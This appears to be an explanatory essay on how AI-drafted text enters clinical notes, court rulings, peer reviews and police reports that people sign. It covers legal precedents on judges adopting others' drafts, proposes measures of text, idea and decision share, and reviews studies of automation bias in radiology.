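# Tracing AI-originated content in records that people sign as their own

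## How an AI draft becomes a signed record

A record is a document or decision that an institution keeps and relies on, such as a clinical note, a court ruling, a peer review of a scientific paper or a police report. It normally carries the name of one person, the signer, who approved it and is responsible for it. Many doctors, judges, reviewers and police officers now start from a draft, which is text, a score or a recommendation that an AI system produces before the signer finishes the record. Since about 2023, it has therefore been unsafe for readers to assume, as they used to, that the signer or a human assistant composed the record. Most of these drafts come from large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word.

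A signer adopts a draft when they accept it, edited or not, as their own statement. Any wording, ideas or verdicts in the record that first appeared in the draft are AI-originated content. The finished record usually doesn't mark these parts, so a later reader sees a single text under the signer's name.

### From the consulting room to the file

The clearest case is in medicine. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI tools for clinical documentation, mostly "ambient" scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. For example, a woman might see her doctor about a three-week cough and mention near the end of the visit that she started a new blood-pressure tablet last month. Some of these tablets cause a cough. The note of her visit goes through five steps.

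1. **Recording.** A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript that labels the speakers. Mistakes can already enter here. One system that O'Kane and colleagues describe turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least sixteen hours a day into at least ten minutes.
2. **Drafting.** A language model, sometimes with access to the patient's earlier records, picks what looks relevant from the transcript and arranges it under headings. In one comparison of products this took about a minute for a fifteen-minute visit. The model may or may not keep the remark about the tablet.
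3. **Review.** The doctor reads the draft, corrects it, cuts and adds. Clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes per note on average. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* makes this step a condition of use: hospitals and practices must ensure that users review and approve the output before anything further happens with it.
4. **Signing.** The doctor approves the text and it becomes the doctor's note.
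5. **Filing and reuse.** The note goes into the patient's electronic record, often by copy and paste. The same recording can also yield a referral or a letter to the patient. Other doctors, insurers, auditors and courts may read the note later. So may another language model, since hospitals have begun to try out AI summaries of long patient files, and one model's draft then becomes another model's source.

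Only someone who has the earlier versions can see what happened between drafting and signing. For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, researchers at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne collected the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the final note for each visit. In routine practice, products differ in how long they store audio and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues note that automatic deletion is the preferred setting where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but after a while the signed note may be the only version left.

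Court orders follow the same steps, except that the draft is based on the case file instead of the conversation. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Chinese courts whose software finds similar cases and drafts judgments, and Brazilian courts that are building their own generative systems for core judicial work. US courts have been more cautious. A judge who uses such a draft edits and signs it, and the order then binds the parties and may guide later judges. A peer reviewer who gives a manuscript to a chatbot gets back a draft assessment, edits it and submits it under their own name to an editor, who relies on it to accept or reject the paper. An AI draft of a police report is often based on audio from an officer's body camera. The officer corrects and signs the draft, and prosecutors and defence lawyers work from the signed report.

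### Wording, facts, reasons and verdict

An AI system can contribute four different things to a record, and they do not always travel together.

Wording is the easiest to notice. The draft changes the patient's "dry, tickly cough" to "persistent non-productive cough", and the doctor leaves it. The choice of facts is what the draft includes and omits. If the model leaves out the tablet, there is no odd phrase to alert the doctor. Reasons connect the facts to a conclusion. For example, the draft might give the patient's recent cold and clear lungs as grounds for suspecting a lingering viral cough. The verdict is the conclusion itself, here the diagnosis and the advice to come back in four weeks. In a court order it is who wins, and in a peer review it is the recommendation to accept or reject.

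A judge might tell an AI program to write a decision dismissing a claim because it was filed too late. The verdict and main reason then come from the judge, and the wording comes from the program. A reviewer might instead ask a chatbot whether a paper deserves publication, agree with the answer, and write the review from scratch. That review contains no AI wording, but its verdict and perhaps all its reasons came from the chatbot.

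The distinction between wording and facts also separates older tools from newer ones. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* distinguishes dictation, which turns a clinician's deliberate speech into text, from ambient scribing, which has to interpret a conversation as well as transcribe it. O'Kane and colleagues' review shows how much interpretation this involves. When different scribes processed the same visit, only 35.8% of the statements in their notes were consistent. Since the conversation was the same each time, the selection of what to record must have come largely from the software.

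According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, the UK's medical-device rules cover products that support diagnosis or treatment, but not some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to check. This distinction is a sensible place to start, but a summary can influence a diagnosis without proposing one. In the evidence that O'Kane and colleagues review, 16.7% of omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them.

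### What a signature attests

A signature on a record can mean "I wrote this", "I checked this and approve it", or "I answer for this". When people wrote their own records, one signature meant all three, and people had little reason to separate them.

Some US rules distinguish signing as the author from signing as a reviewer or approver. *Signature manifestations*, a section of the federal food and drug regulations (eCFR), requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". Most clinical notes, rulings and police reports don't state what the signature means.

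By contrast, Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, does not require a doctor to document who transcribed an entry, though the doctor must sign it. *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs the programme, defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", which does not include authorship. The agency revised the fact sheet in July 2025 and now treats AI scribes like human ones. According to *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a notice from LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, the clinician's signature must now also authenticate entries that AI or dictation software transcribed.

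A signature can mean "I wrote this", "I checked this" or "I answer for this". The first two are statements about the past and can be false. The third is a commitment, which the signer makes just by signing. A signature can therefore be valid as an acceptance of responsibility without being any evidence that the signer read the text closely.

Signers may misjudge how much of a text is their own. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with an AI writing coach. Suggestions appeared in grey in the editor and turned black like the rest of the text once the writer accepted them. Participants' sense that the text was theirs fell by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale when they had help, though some of that drop may come from comparing an email with a proposal. The comparison between participants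 who got generic suggestions and those whose suggestions imitated their own style is more telling. With imitation, the sense of ownership recovered by about 0.43 points, even though the proportion of AI text rose by five percentage points.

### An older version of the problem: findings by the winning lawyer

Judges were signing other people's drafts long before AI. In a US federal trial without a jury, the judge has to set out findings of fact and conclusions of law. For decades, many judges announced who had won, asked the winner's lawyers to write the findings, and signed them.

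*United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1964) is a clear example of a judge adopting text that others wrote. The government had sued to undo a merger of two gas-pipeline companies. The trial judge ruled for the companies from the bench, declined to write an opinion and told their lawyers to prepare the findings. The lawyers submitted 130 findings and one conclusion of law, and the judge apparently adopted every finding word for word. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the findings were not the product of the judge's own mind, but said they were "formally his" and would stand if the evidence supported them. It added that findings from a disinterested mind are more useful on appeal, and it reversed the judgment. In a footnote, it quoted Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had warned new judges that lawyers' findings "won't be worth the paper they are written on" to an appeals court trying to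 learn why the judge decided as he did.

Later courts cite the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A schoolteacher sued the city for sex discrimination after it chose a man over her for recreation director. The trial judge issued a short memorandum in her favour with the main reasons, asked her lawyers to expand it into detailed findings, let the city object at length, and then issued the court's findings. The appeals court thought this way of preparing the decision called for close scrutiny, and reversed it.

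The Supreme Court disagreed. It repeated its criticism of judges who copy, and acknowledged that lawyers who know they have already won may exaggerate. But it held that even when a judge adopts proposed findings verbatim, "the findings are those of the court", and an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous. To do so, the appeals judges must be firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake; it is not enough that they would have weighed the evidence differently.

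The Court in *Anderson* did not need to settle the question of word-for-word copying, because the judge's final findings differed considerably from the lawyers' version in organisation and content. Its remark about verbatim copying relied on earlier decisions such as *El Paso*, and it concerns findings of fact. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on judicial copying, shows that US courts are noticeably stricter about copied reasons. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), one federal appeals court refused to apply *Anderson* to a judge who had issued one side's proposed opinion almost unchanged, because an opinion is supposed to prove to the parties that the judge wrestled with their arguments.

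Two other cases in the collection bear even more directly on AI drafts. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), the judge had copied about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its typing errors. The appeals court found the resulting findings inadequate but was sure the judge had at least read the brief, because the winner could point to about 94 places where the judge had changed it. In *Gerenstein v. Williams* (2001), a New York appeals court faced a similar complaint but could not check it because the proposed findings were not in the file. It concluded that the trial judge had more likely evaluated the evidence independently and agreed with the proposed findings. People who read AI-assisted records today are usually in the New York court's position, without the draft to compare. They are arguably worse off, because a lawyer's draft has a known slant and, in a well-run case, the opponent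 can challenge it before the judge signs.

### Why institutions want drafts, and why origin still matters

The strongest reason for using AI drafts is that they save time. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3% of simulated primary-care visits without a scribe and 11.2% with one. Gains are smaller in real clinics. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians by Rotenstein and colleagues, which linked adopting a scribe to 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. O'Kane and colleagues found that studies with declared financial ties to the product reported more consistently favourable time savings, which is a reason to discount the larger claims somewhat. Judges have a similar motive, since much of their drafting consists of nearly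 identical judgments.

Completeness is another reason. People who write under time pressure leave things out. In one nursing study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, staff never wrote down half of the patient problems they discussed aloud. Reviewers also rate AI notes highly for organisation and thoroughness and often prefer them, although the notes tend to score lower for accuracy than for readability.

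Origin still matters because institutions use records as evidence of what the signer thought. In *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), another of the rulings that LLRX collected, a Massachusetts court said that requiring judges to make findings forces them to articulate their reasoning as they decide, assures the parties of a fair hearing, and shows an appeals court what the decision rests on. A doctor's own note similarly shows the next doctor the reasoning behind a decision, whereas O'Kane and colleagues describe an AI note as a version of the consultation "authored by neither party present".

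How much a record should be trusted also depends on who or what drafted it. One reason the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Anderson* for deferring to trial judges is that only they can observe a witness's demeanour and tone of voice, and a program working from a transcript observes neither. If a thousand doctors use the same AI scribe, their notes can share the same kind of omission, which someone comparing them could easily mistake for independent agreement.

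It would help to know how much of a given record is effectively AI-authored, but the case of the woman with the cough shows why that is hard to determine. Suppose one doctor rewrites every sentence of the draft but keeps its diagnosis and never notices the missing tablet. Another doctor has already said the diagnosis and the reasons for it aloud during the visit, finds them correctly written up in the draft, and signs without changing a word. Counting the words that survive from the draft would credit the first note to the doctor and the second to the AI, even though the first keeps the AI's diagnosis and the second records the doctor's own.

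## Ways to measure how much of a record is AI-authored

The two notes about the woman with the cough are hard to compare because "how much" can refer to words, ideas or decisions. Each of the three has its own measure, from 0 to 1.

- **Text share** is the number of words in a record that came from an AI draft, divided by all the words in the record.
- **Idea share** is the number of claims, reasons and choices of structure that came from an AI, whoever worded them, divided by all those in the record.
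- **Decision share** is the number of decisions that would have been different had the signer seen no draft, divided by all the decisions.

The doctor who rewrote every sentence but kept the draft's diagnosis signed a note with a text share near 0 and a high idea share. The doctor who changed nothing had already said everything in the draft aloud during the visit, so that note had a text share of 1 and an idea share near 0. Decision share is harder to measure than either, because it depends on what the signer would have decided without the draft.

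A newspaper dispute in August 2026 involved the same distinction between text share and idea share. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a detection program labelled an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. His editor defended the piece as reflecting the author's own argument, but offered no chat logs or other evidence of how it was written. The program could be right that AI generated the text even if the editor was also right that the argument was Druckenmiller's.

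### Counting words

The simplest way to estimate text share is to save the draft and compare it with the signed version. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the formula that the vendor of one AI scribe used for notes at the University of California, Davis:

retention = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ words in the final note)

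Additions, substitutions and deletions all count as edits. If a doctor replaces 40 words of a 400-word draft, retention is 1 − 40/400 = 0.9, and the text share is also 0.9. If the doctor instead adds 100 words, the final note has 500 words, and retention and text share are both 0.8.

Deletions make retention lower than text share. If a doctor cuts a 400-word draft to 200 words and adds nothing, retention is 1 − 200/200 = 0, even though the AI wrote every remaining word. If the doctor cuts it to 100 words, retention is 1 − 300/100 = −2, which is meaningless as a fraction. In general, retention equals text share minus the ratio of deleted words to words in the final note. A low score can therefore mean that the doctor wrote most of the note, or only that the draft was wordy. Leaving deletions out of the formula fixes this. They are still worth reporting separately, since a signer who cuts a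 draft has probably read at least part of it.

Retention also presupposes a single draft. Someone who works with a chatbot may ask for a full version, then a new opening, then a better sentence, and paste in pieces of each. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, devised a measure for this kind of writing. In their first experiment 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, and in the second 400 people wrote a product pitch of 100 to 125 words. Half of each group had a chatbot. The instructions promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. The researchers saved every conversation and calculated what they call adoption in four steps:

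1. Split the final text into all its runs of *n* consecutive words. They used runs of ten for the stories and three for the pitches.
2. Look for each run in everything the chatbot wrote for that person.
3. If there is a match, find the earliest chatbot output that contains the run and check the request that produced it. If the person had already written the run in that request, count it as human.
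4. Divide the number of runs that came from the AI by the number of all runs.

The third step is very important in offices because, without it, an official who pasted in her own paragraph for a spelling check would appear to have copied it from the AI.

The result also depends on *n*. Short runs match by chance because any two decisions on the same subject share phrases, but long runs miss text that was only lightly edited. If a signer changed every tenth word of a draft, no run of ten would survive, and measured adoption would be 0 even though nine-tenths of the words were still the AI's.

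To detect paraphrases, Jo and Raghavan compare sentences by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. They count a sentence as the AI's if its cosine similarity to some sentence from the chatbot is at least 0.85 (identical lists score 1) and nothing similar appears in the person's own request. The second version of adoption is the share of the text's words that are in these sentences.

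The two versions correlated closely, at 0.94 or more for the stories and 0.89 or more for the pitches. They therefore ranked people in nearly the same order, but may not have given the same fractions. Most participants kept either a lot of the AI's text or very little, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In an office where people habitually paraphrase their drafts, the two versions could differ much more.

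Adoption also varied with the bonus people were promised. The median for the pitches was 0.87 among those promised a bonus for quality and 0.67 among those promised one for originality. A text share measured in one office may therefore be a poor guide to the share in another office that has the same software but different targets.

Measuring wording alone may miss some of what AI contributed to a record. In the story experiment, the chatbot's first drafts were very similar to one another. People's edits removed nearly all of the extra similarity in wording before they submitted their stories, but by most of the embedding measures, the AI-assisted stories were still more alike than those people wrote alone. Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so they don't measure ideas alone. Still, the result suggests that a signer can reduce the share of AI-written text while keeping much of the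 AI's contribution beyond the wording.

### Counting ideas

To calculate idea share, someone has to split a record into separate ideas and decide where each came from. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, do this for peer reviews, sentence by sentence. They had language models rework human reviews, nearly all from before 2022. One of those models, GPT-4o, also compared each new sentence with what the human had supplied. The idea counted as human if the human's text implied the whole sentence, as hybrid if it implied only part, and as the AI's if it implied none.

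When the models paraphrased a review, all the wording was the AI's, but 82% to 91% of sentences carried human ideas, depending on the model. GPT-4o classified another 5.5% to 8.8% as purely AI ideas, although a paraphrase shouldn't contain any. Either the models added their own points or GPT-4o misjudged some sentences, and we can't tell which from the figures. This method therefore can't distinguish an AI idea share of a few percent from zero.

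The AI's idea share can depend heavily on how hybrid sentences are counted. In another condition, the models received the paper and three to five criticisms in the reviewer's own words, and expanded the criticisms into a full review. With GPT-4o as the writer, 26.8% of sentences were human, 68.8% hybrid and 4.5% AI. The idea share is then 4.5% if hybrids count as human, 73.3% if they count as AI and about 39% if they count as half. None of these is obviously correct, so reports of an idea share for this sort of collaboration should list the hybrids separately.

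The measured share also depends on the size of the unit. Rajendhran and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation. For one of their tests, 17 computer-science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories by hand from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the stories themselves. The text share is essentially 0. The idea share is close to 1 if each outline item counts as one idea, but lower if every image and line of dialogue counts, because the writers had to invent those.

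*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) measures the human contribution without labelling ideas one at a time. It defines that contribution as I(x, y) ÷ I(y), where x is what the person typed, y is the finished output, I(y) is the information in the output, and I(x, y) is the part of that information that the person's input accounts for. The less likely a model was to produce a passage, the more information the passage carries. If an output carries 100 bits, and 60 of them become predictable once the person's instructions are known, the human contribution is 0.6.

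Measuring a record's content in bits has the advantage of giving little weight to boilerplate, which is predictable. But it can also give little weight to what matters most in the record. If approval and refusal are equally likely, the verdict on an application carries one bit, less than an unusual surname.

Both approaches also miss omissions. If the draft leaves out the woman's blood-pressure tablet and the doctor doesn't notice, there is no sentence to classify and no information to measure. Only the decision share would reflect the omission, and only if the doctor would have changed the prescription after seeing the tablet in the notes.

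### Measuring movement towards the draft

When a decision is a number, such as a sum of compensation, there is a standard measure of how far a draft moved the person who signs. Psychologists call it the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (draft − first answer)

Suppose an official reads a claim and thinks 10,000 euros is right. The official then sees an AI draft with a figure of 14,000 and signs for 13,000. The weight of advice is (13,000 − 10,000) ÷ (14,000 − 10,000) = 0.75, which means the official moved three-quarters of the way to the draft's figure. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the draft, and a weight of 1 means they accepted it in full.

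Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found average weights between 0.32 and 0.48, depending on how good the advice seemed. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from people who accept it completely in 30% of cases and ignore it in the rest. In an office, the first pattern would mean that the draft influenced every decision, while the second would mean that officials signed nearly a third of the decisions exactly as drafted. Readers can tell these patterns apart only if the whole distribution is reported.

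The formula also needs rules for awkward cases. If the official in the example signed for 15,000, the weight would be 1.25. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* sets such values to 1, as is common practice, and reports that they make up about 6% of cases in the literature. If the first answer equals the draft, the formula divides by zero.

### An office that signs 1,000 decisions

For example, an office that approves or refuses applications might sign 1,000 decisions of equal length. Officials write 400 of them without AI and start the other 600 from AI drafts, whose words make up 90% of the final text of those decisions. The text share for the whole office is 600 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000 = 54%.

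That figure doesn't tell us the decision share. Counting how often officials agree with their drafts wouldn't help much, since they might have reached the same decisions alone. In one study that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. In another, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. The tasks and people differed, so the gap between the two figures is meaningless, but people can clearly agree with an algorithm often even when it rarely changes their decisions.

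A better method is to assign drafts to applications at random. Courts have allowed something similar. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which judges saw risk scores for an essentially random subset of arrested people. As a hypothetical example, the office might run such a trial on applications like its 600 and find that officials approve 70% with a draft and 62% without. For simplicity, this example ignores sampling error.

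Drafts may have changed more than 8% of the decisions, because a draft can turn a refusal into an approval or an approval into a refusal, and these changes partly cancel out in the approval rate. If *a* is the fraction of cases that go from refusal to approval and *b* is the fraction that go from approval to refusal, the trial shows only that *a* − *b* = 0.08. The total fraction changed is *a* + *b*, which equals 0.08 + 2*b*.

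The total is smallest when *b* is 0, which gives 8%, and largest when *b* is largest. Every case in *b* is one that officials would approve without a draft and refuse with one. They approve 62% of cases without a draft and refuse 30% with one, so *b* can't exceed 30%. At that limit, *a* is 38% and the total is 68%. For the 600 drafted decisions, the range is 48 to 408, so the office's decision share is between 4.8% and 40.8%. The table shows how the same two approval rates fit both extremes.

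| What happens to the application | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with or without a draft | 372 | 192 |
| Refusal with or without a draft | 180 | 0 |
| Refusal without a draft, approval with one | 48 | 228 |
| Approval without a draft, refusal with one | 0 | 180 |
| **Decisions changed** | **48** | **408** |

The right-hand column is extreme because it requires the draft to reverse every refusal that officials would have made alone, but the approval rates cannot exclude it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that such limits are the tightest this kind of trial allows when nothing else is known about the cases. A larger trial would measure the 70% and the 62% more precisely but would not narrow the range. *Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments* (2024) gives a similar example, in which averages of 0.8 and 0.4 fit either 40 or 80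 affected units out of 100.

If we assume that drafts can only push officials towards approval, *b* is 0 and the range narrows to exactly 8%. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) applies the same logic to televised debates. The assumption might be reasonable for software that drafts only approvals, but it is hard to defend for software that also drafts refusals.

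Kallus shows that information about the cases also narrows the range. For example, half the applications might have complete files, with officials approving 98% of these with a draft and 96% without. For the incomplete half, the rates might be 42% and 28%. The overall rates would still be 70% and 62%, but *b* can't exceed 2% among complete files, because officials with drafts refuse only 2% of them. Calculating the upper limit for each half and averaging the two lowers it from 68% to 38%. The range narrows to a single value only in unusual situations, for example if officials without drafts decided every case of a given type the same way.

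### Recording a first answer

Approval rates cannot show which individual decisions the draft changed. To find out, the office needs the official's own answer from before the draft appeared. Experiments on advice usually collect an initial answer like this. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final prediction.

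Suppose the officials write down "approve" or "refuse" before opening each of the 600 drafts, and 90 final decisions differ from the first answer. If 69 changed from refusal to approval and 21 from approval to refusal, the net gain is 48 approvals, or 8%, as in the trial. The office now has a count of 90 changed decisions instead of a range from 48 to 408, and its decision share is 9%.

The count depends on careful first answers, but an official who knows that a draft is coming may answer carelessly. People also change their minds on a second look even without a draft, so some of the 90 might have changed anyway. A comparison group that reconsiders its first answers without seeing a draft would show roughly how many.

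A more serious problem is that people treat the AI's draft differently once they have given their own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group revised 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers, or 0.7%.

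That 0.7% may understate the AI's influence. Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when radiologists saw its answers from the start and on 89% when they answered first. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, the order alone changed at least about 2% of answers, roughly three times as many as the second group visibly revised. These numbers are rough, since there were only 19 participants, but they illustrate a limit of the method. Asking for a first answer measures the draft's influence on people who have already committed to a view, while most signers open the draft first.

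*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites studies in which people who answered before seeing advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, so an office may want to adopt the practice for that reason alone. If it only wants to measure its usual process, it can ask for first answers in a random sample of cases and compare the final approval rate there with the rate in ordinary drafted cases. A difference would suggest that the first answers had changed the process. Equal rates would suggest that they hadn't, but wouldn't prove it, since opposite changes can cancel out here too.

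### Three hard cases

Combining the three shares into one score can hide which parts of the work the AI did. A set of rulings that judges decided and an AI worded could average about one half, the same as a set that an AI decided and judges worded. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale can capture AI involvement, and proposes separate labels for matters such as how a passage came about, who controlled the process and who reviewed the result.

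| Case | Text share | Idea share | Decision share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decision that an AI worded | Near 1 | Near 0, if the AI added no reasons | 0 |
| An AI verdict that the signer put in their own words | Near 0 | From near 0 to 1 | From 0 to 1 |
| A draft that the signer would have written anyway | 1 | Depends on the evidence | 0 |

When a judge decides to dismiss a late claim and tells an AI program to write the ruling, the shares work well if the judge's instruction is kept, because a reader can check each sentence of the ruling against it. If the program adds a second ground for dismissal and the judge leaves it in, the AI's idea share rises but its decision share stays at 0. The addition could matter on appeal, because the added ground might be the one that fails.

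If an official retypes an AI draft word for word, the AI's share of the text is 100%, but software that logs only pasted text would record the official as the author. Comparing the decision with the saved draft reveals the copying. If the official rephrases the draft, the two texts no longer share runs of ten words, and comparing embeddings detects only the closer paraphrases. The hardest case to measure is an official who reads only the word "refuse" at the top of the draft and then writes all the reasons. If the decision contains twenty claims and only the refusal came from the AI, the AI's share of the ideas is 5%. That one claim still determined the outcome if the official would otherwise have approved the application.

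If the signer would have written the same thing without the AI's draft, the decision share is 0 by definition. The idea share depends on what evidence exists of the signer's earlier thinking. A doctor who explained the diagnosis aloud has a transcript to prove it, but an official who silently reached the same view as the draft has no such evidence, so the draft will look like the source. If signers wrote down their own answer before seeing the draft, that would show who reached the verdict first, but not who came up with the reasons.

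This case also distorts the weight of advice, which is undefined when the first answer and the draft agree. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed 16 such trials from its analysis, only 2% of the total. In an office with good drafts, such cases could be the great majority. Suppose first answers and drafts agree in 500 of the 600 cases, and officials switch to the draft in 90 of the other 100. If each switch scores 1 and each refusal scores 0, the average weight of advice is 0.9, even though the drafts changed only 15% of the 600 decisions.

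## How a draft shifts the judgment of the person who signs

People who see an answer before giving their own tend to give one closer to it. When the answer comes from a machine, researchers often call this tendency automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested for it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to the image they saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten grades were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

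Every group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The group sizes and average experience below come from a news report, Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average mammography experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
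| Nearly 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists seem to have followed wrong suggestions about as often as right ones. They agreed with 79.7% of the right suggestions, and they gave a wrong grade in 80.2% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The comparison assumes that most of those wrong grades were the suggested one. The most experienced radiologists gave a wrong grade in 54.5% of the cases with a wrong suggestion, so they resisted more often, though far from reliably.

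The researchers acknowledge that the experiment had no condition without AI, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done alone. It measures only the gap between their accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones, which was about 60 points for the least experienced. If that group would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have scored 30% alone, those figures would be about 50 and 10.

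This matters for whether such a system is worth having. If the cases are all equally hard, a system that is right in a fraction *p* of them raises overall accuracy only if

*p* > (*u* − *w*) ÷ (*r* − *w*)

The system would have to be right at least 67% of the time if *u* were 60%, but only 17% of the time if *u* were 30%.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study that does have an unaided baseline. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. Where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. But where the tool flagged something harmless, their specificity, the share of healthy cases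 they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%.

Blindly following the AI can't explain that improvement. One possible reason is that the tool scored each flagged region out of 100 and displayed anything from 10 upwards. On one normal mammogram, where no score was above 35, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region without the AI and only two did with it. A low score may have reassured them. But everyone read the cases unaided first, so practice could also have contributed.

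False alarms had the opposite effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the number of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected readers, as it did in Dratsch's experiment, though these groups were tiny.

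### Why a draft might pull

At least four mechanisms could produce results like these, and they don't all predict the same things.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) summarises the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a value that the person saw first, even if the value carries no information. The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from that value and stop adjusting too early. If AI drafts work this way, an official setting a sum of compensation should choose a figure closer to the draft's than they would have chosen without it, though usually not the same, whoever or whatever suggested the draft's figure.

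A signer may instead treat the draft as evidence. Following a system that has been right nine times out of ten is often sensible. If trust explains the draft's influence, that influence should grow as the system's record improves and as signers doubt their own ability more, and it should largely disappear once they know the source is unreliable. The least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study fit this pattern. Diagnostic Imaging reports that their median ratings were nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill.

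Accepting a draft also takes less work than writing a replacement. If signers mainly want to save effort, we would expect them to finish sooner, look less at the underlying evidence, and accept drafts whole rather than shift their judgment partway toward them. We would expect them to do all of this more when they are busy.

Finally, a draft influences which facts the signer thinks about. If it leaves out the cough patient's blood-pressure tablet, for example, the signer may not think of it either. Omissions should therefore do more damage than false statements, and a draft should be able to change a verdict without proposing one. Even a careful and sceptical signer is vulnerable, because the effect doesn't depend on trust or laziness.

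The Nottingham pilot fits this last prediction fairly well, since the tool's omissions hurt readers' performance but its false additions did not. Eye tracking also showed that readers looked less intently at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 unaided. That difference is small, and readers who were saving effort would show it too.

Researchers can test whether trust affects a judgment by changing the stated source of the advice. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* describes a design in which people make sports-related estimates after seeing a high or a low reference value, which the experimenters attribute either to a human expert or to an AI. Anchoring is enough to explain the effect if high values raise estimates equally under both labels, but trust must play a part if the size of the effect depends on the label.

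Existing results suggest that people don't give advice extra weight when it is labeled as coming from a machine. In *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, followed an algorithm's prediction no more than identical advice from a human expert. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalyses experiments in which mock jurors received conflicting sentencing recommendations from a judge and an AI system. Mitigating circumstances changed the sentences, but which source recommended which sentence made no significant difference. Neither result shows that advice has no effect, because every participant received some.

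A system's track record could still matter more than its label. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tests this with 420 psychology students. The assistant argues for the correct answer on all four opening questions for some students and on none of them for others. It then disagrees with each student on the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which initially averaged 95%. If students defer mainly because they trust the assistant, those with the unhelpful one should keep their answers, so some other mechanism must be responsible if they give way too.

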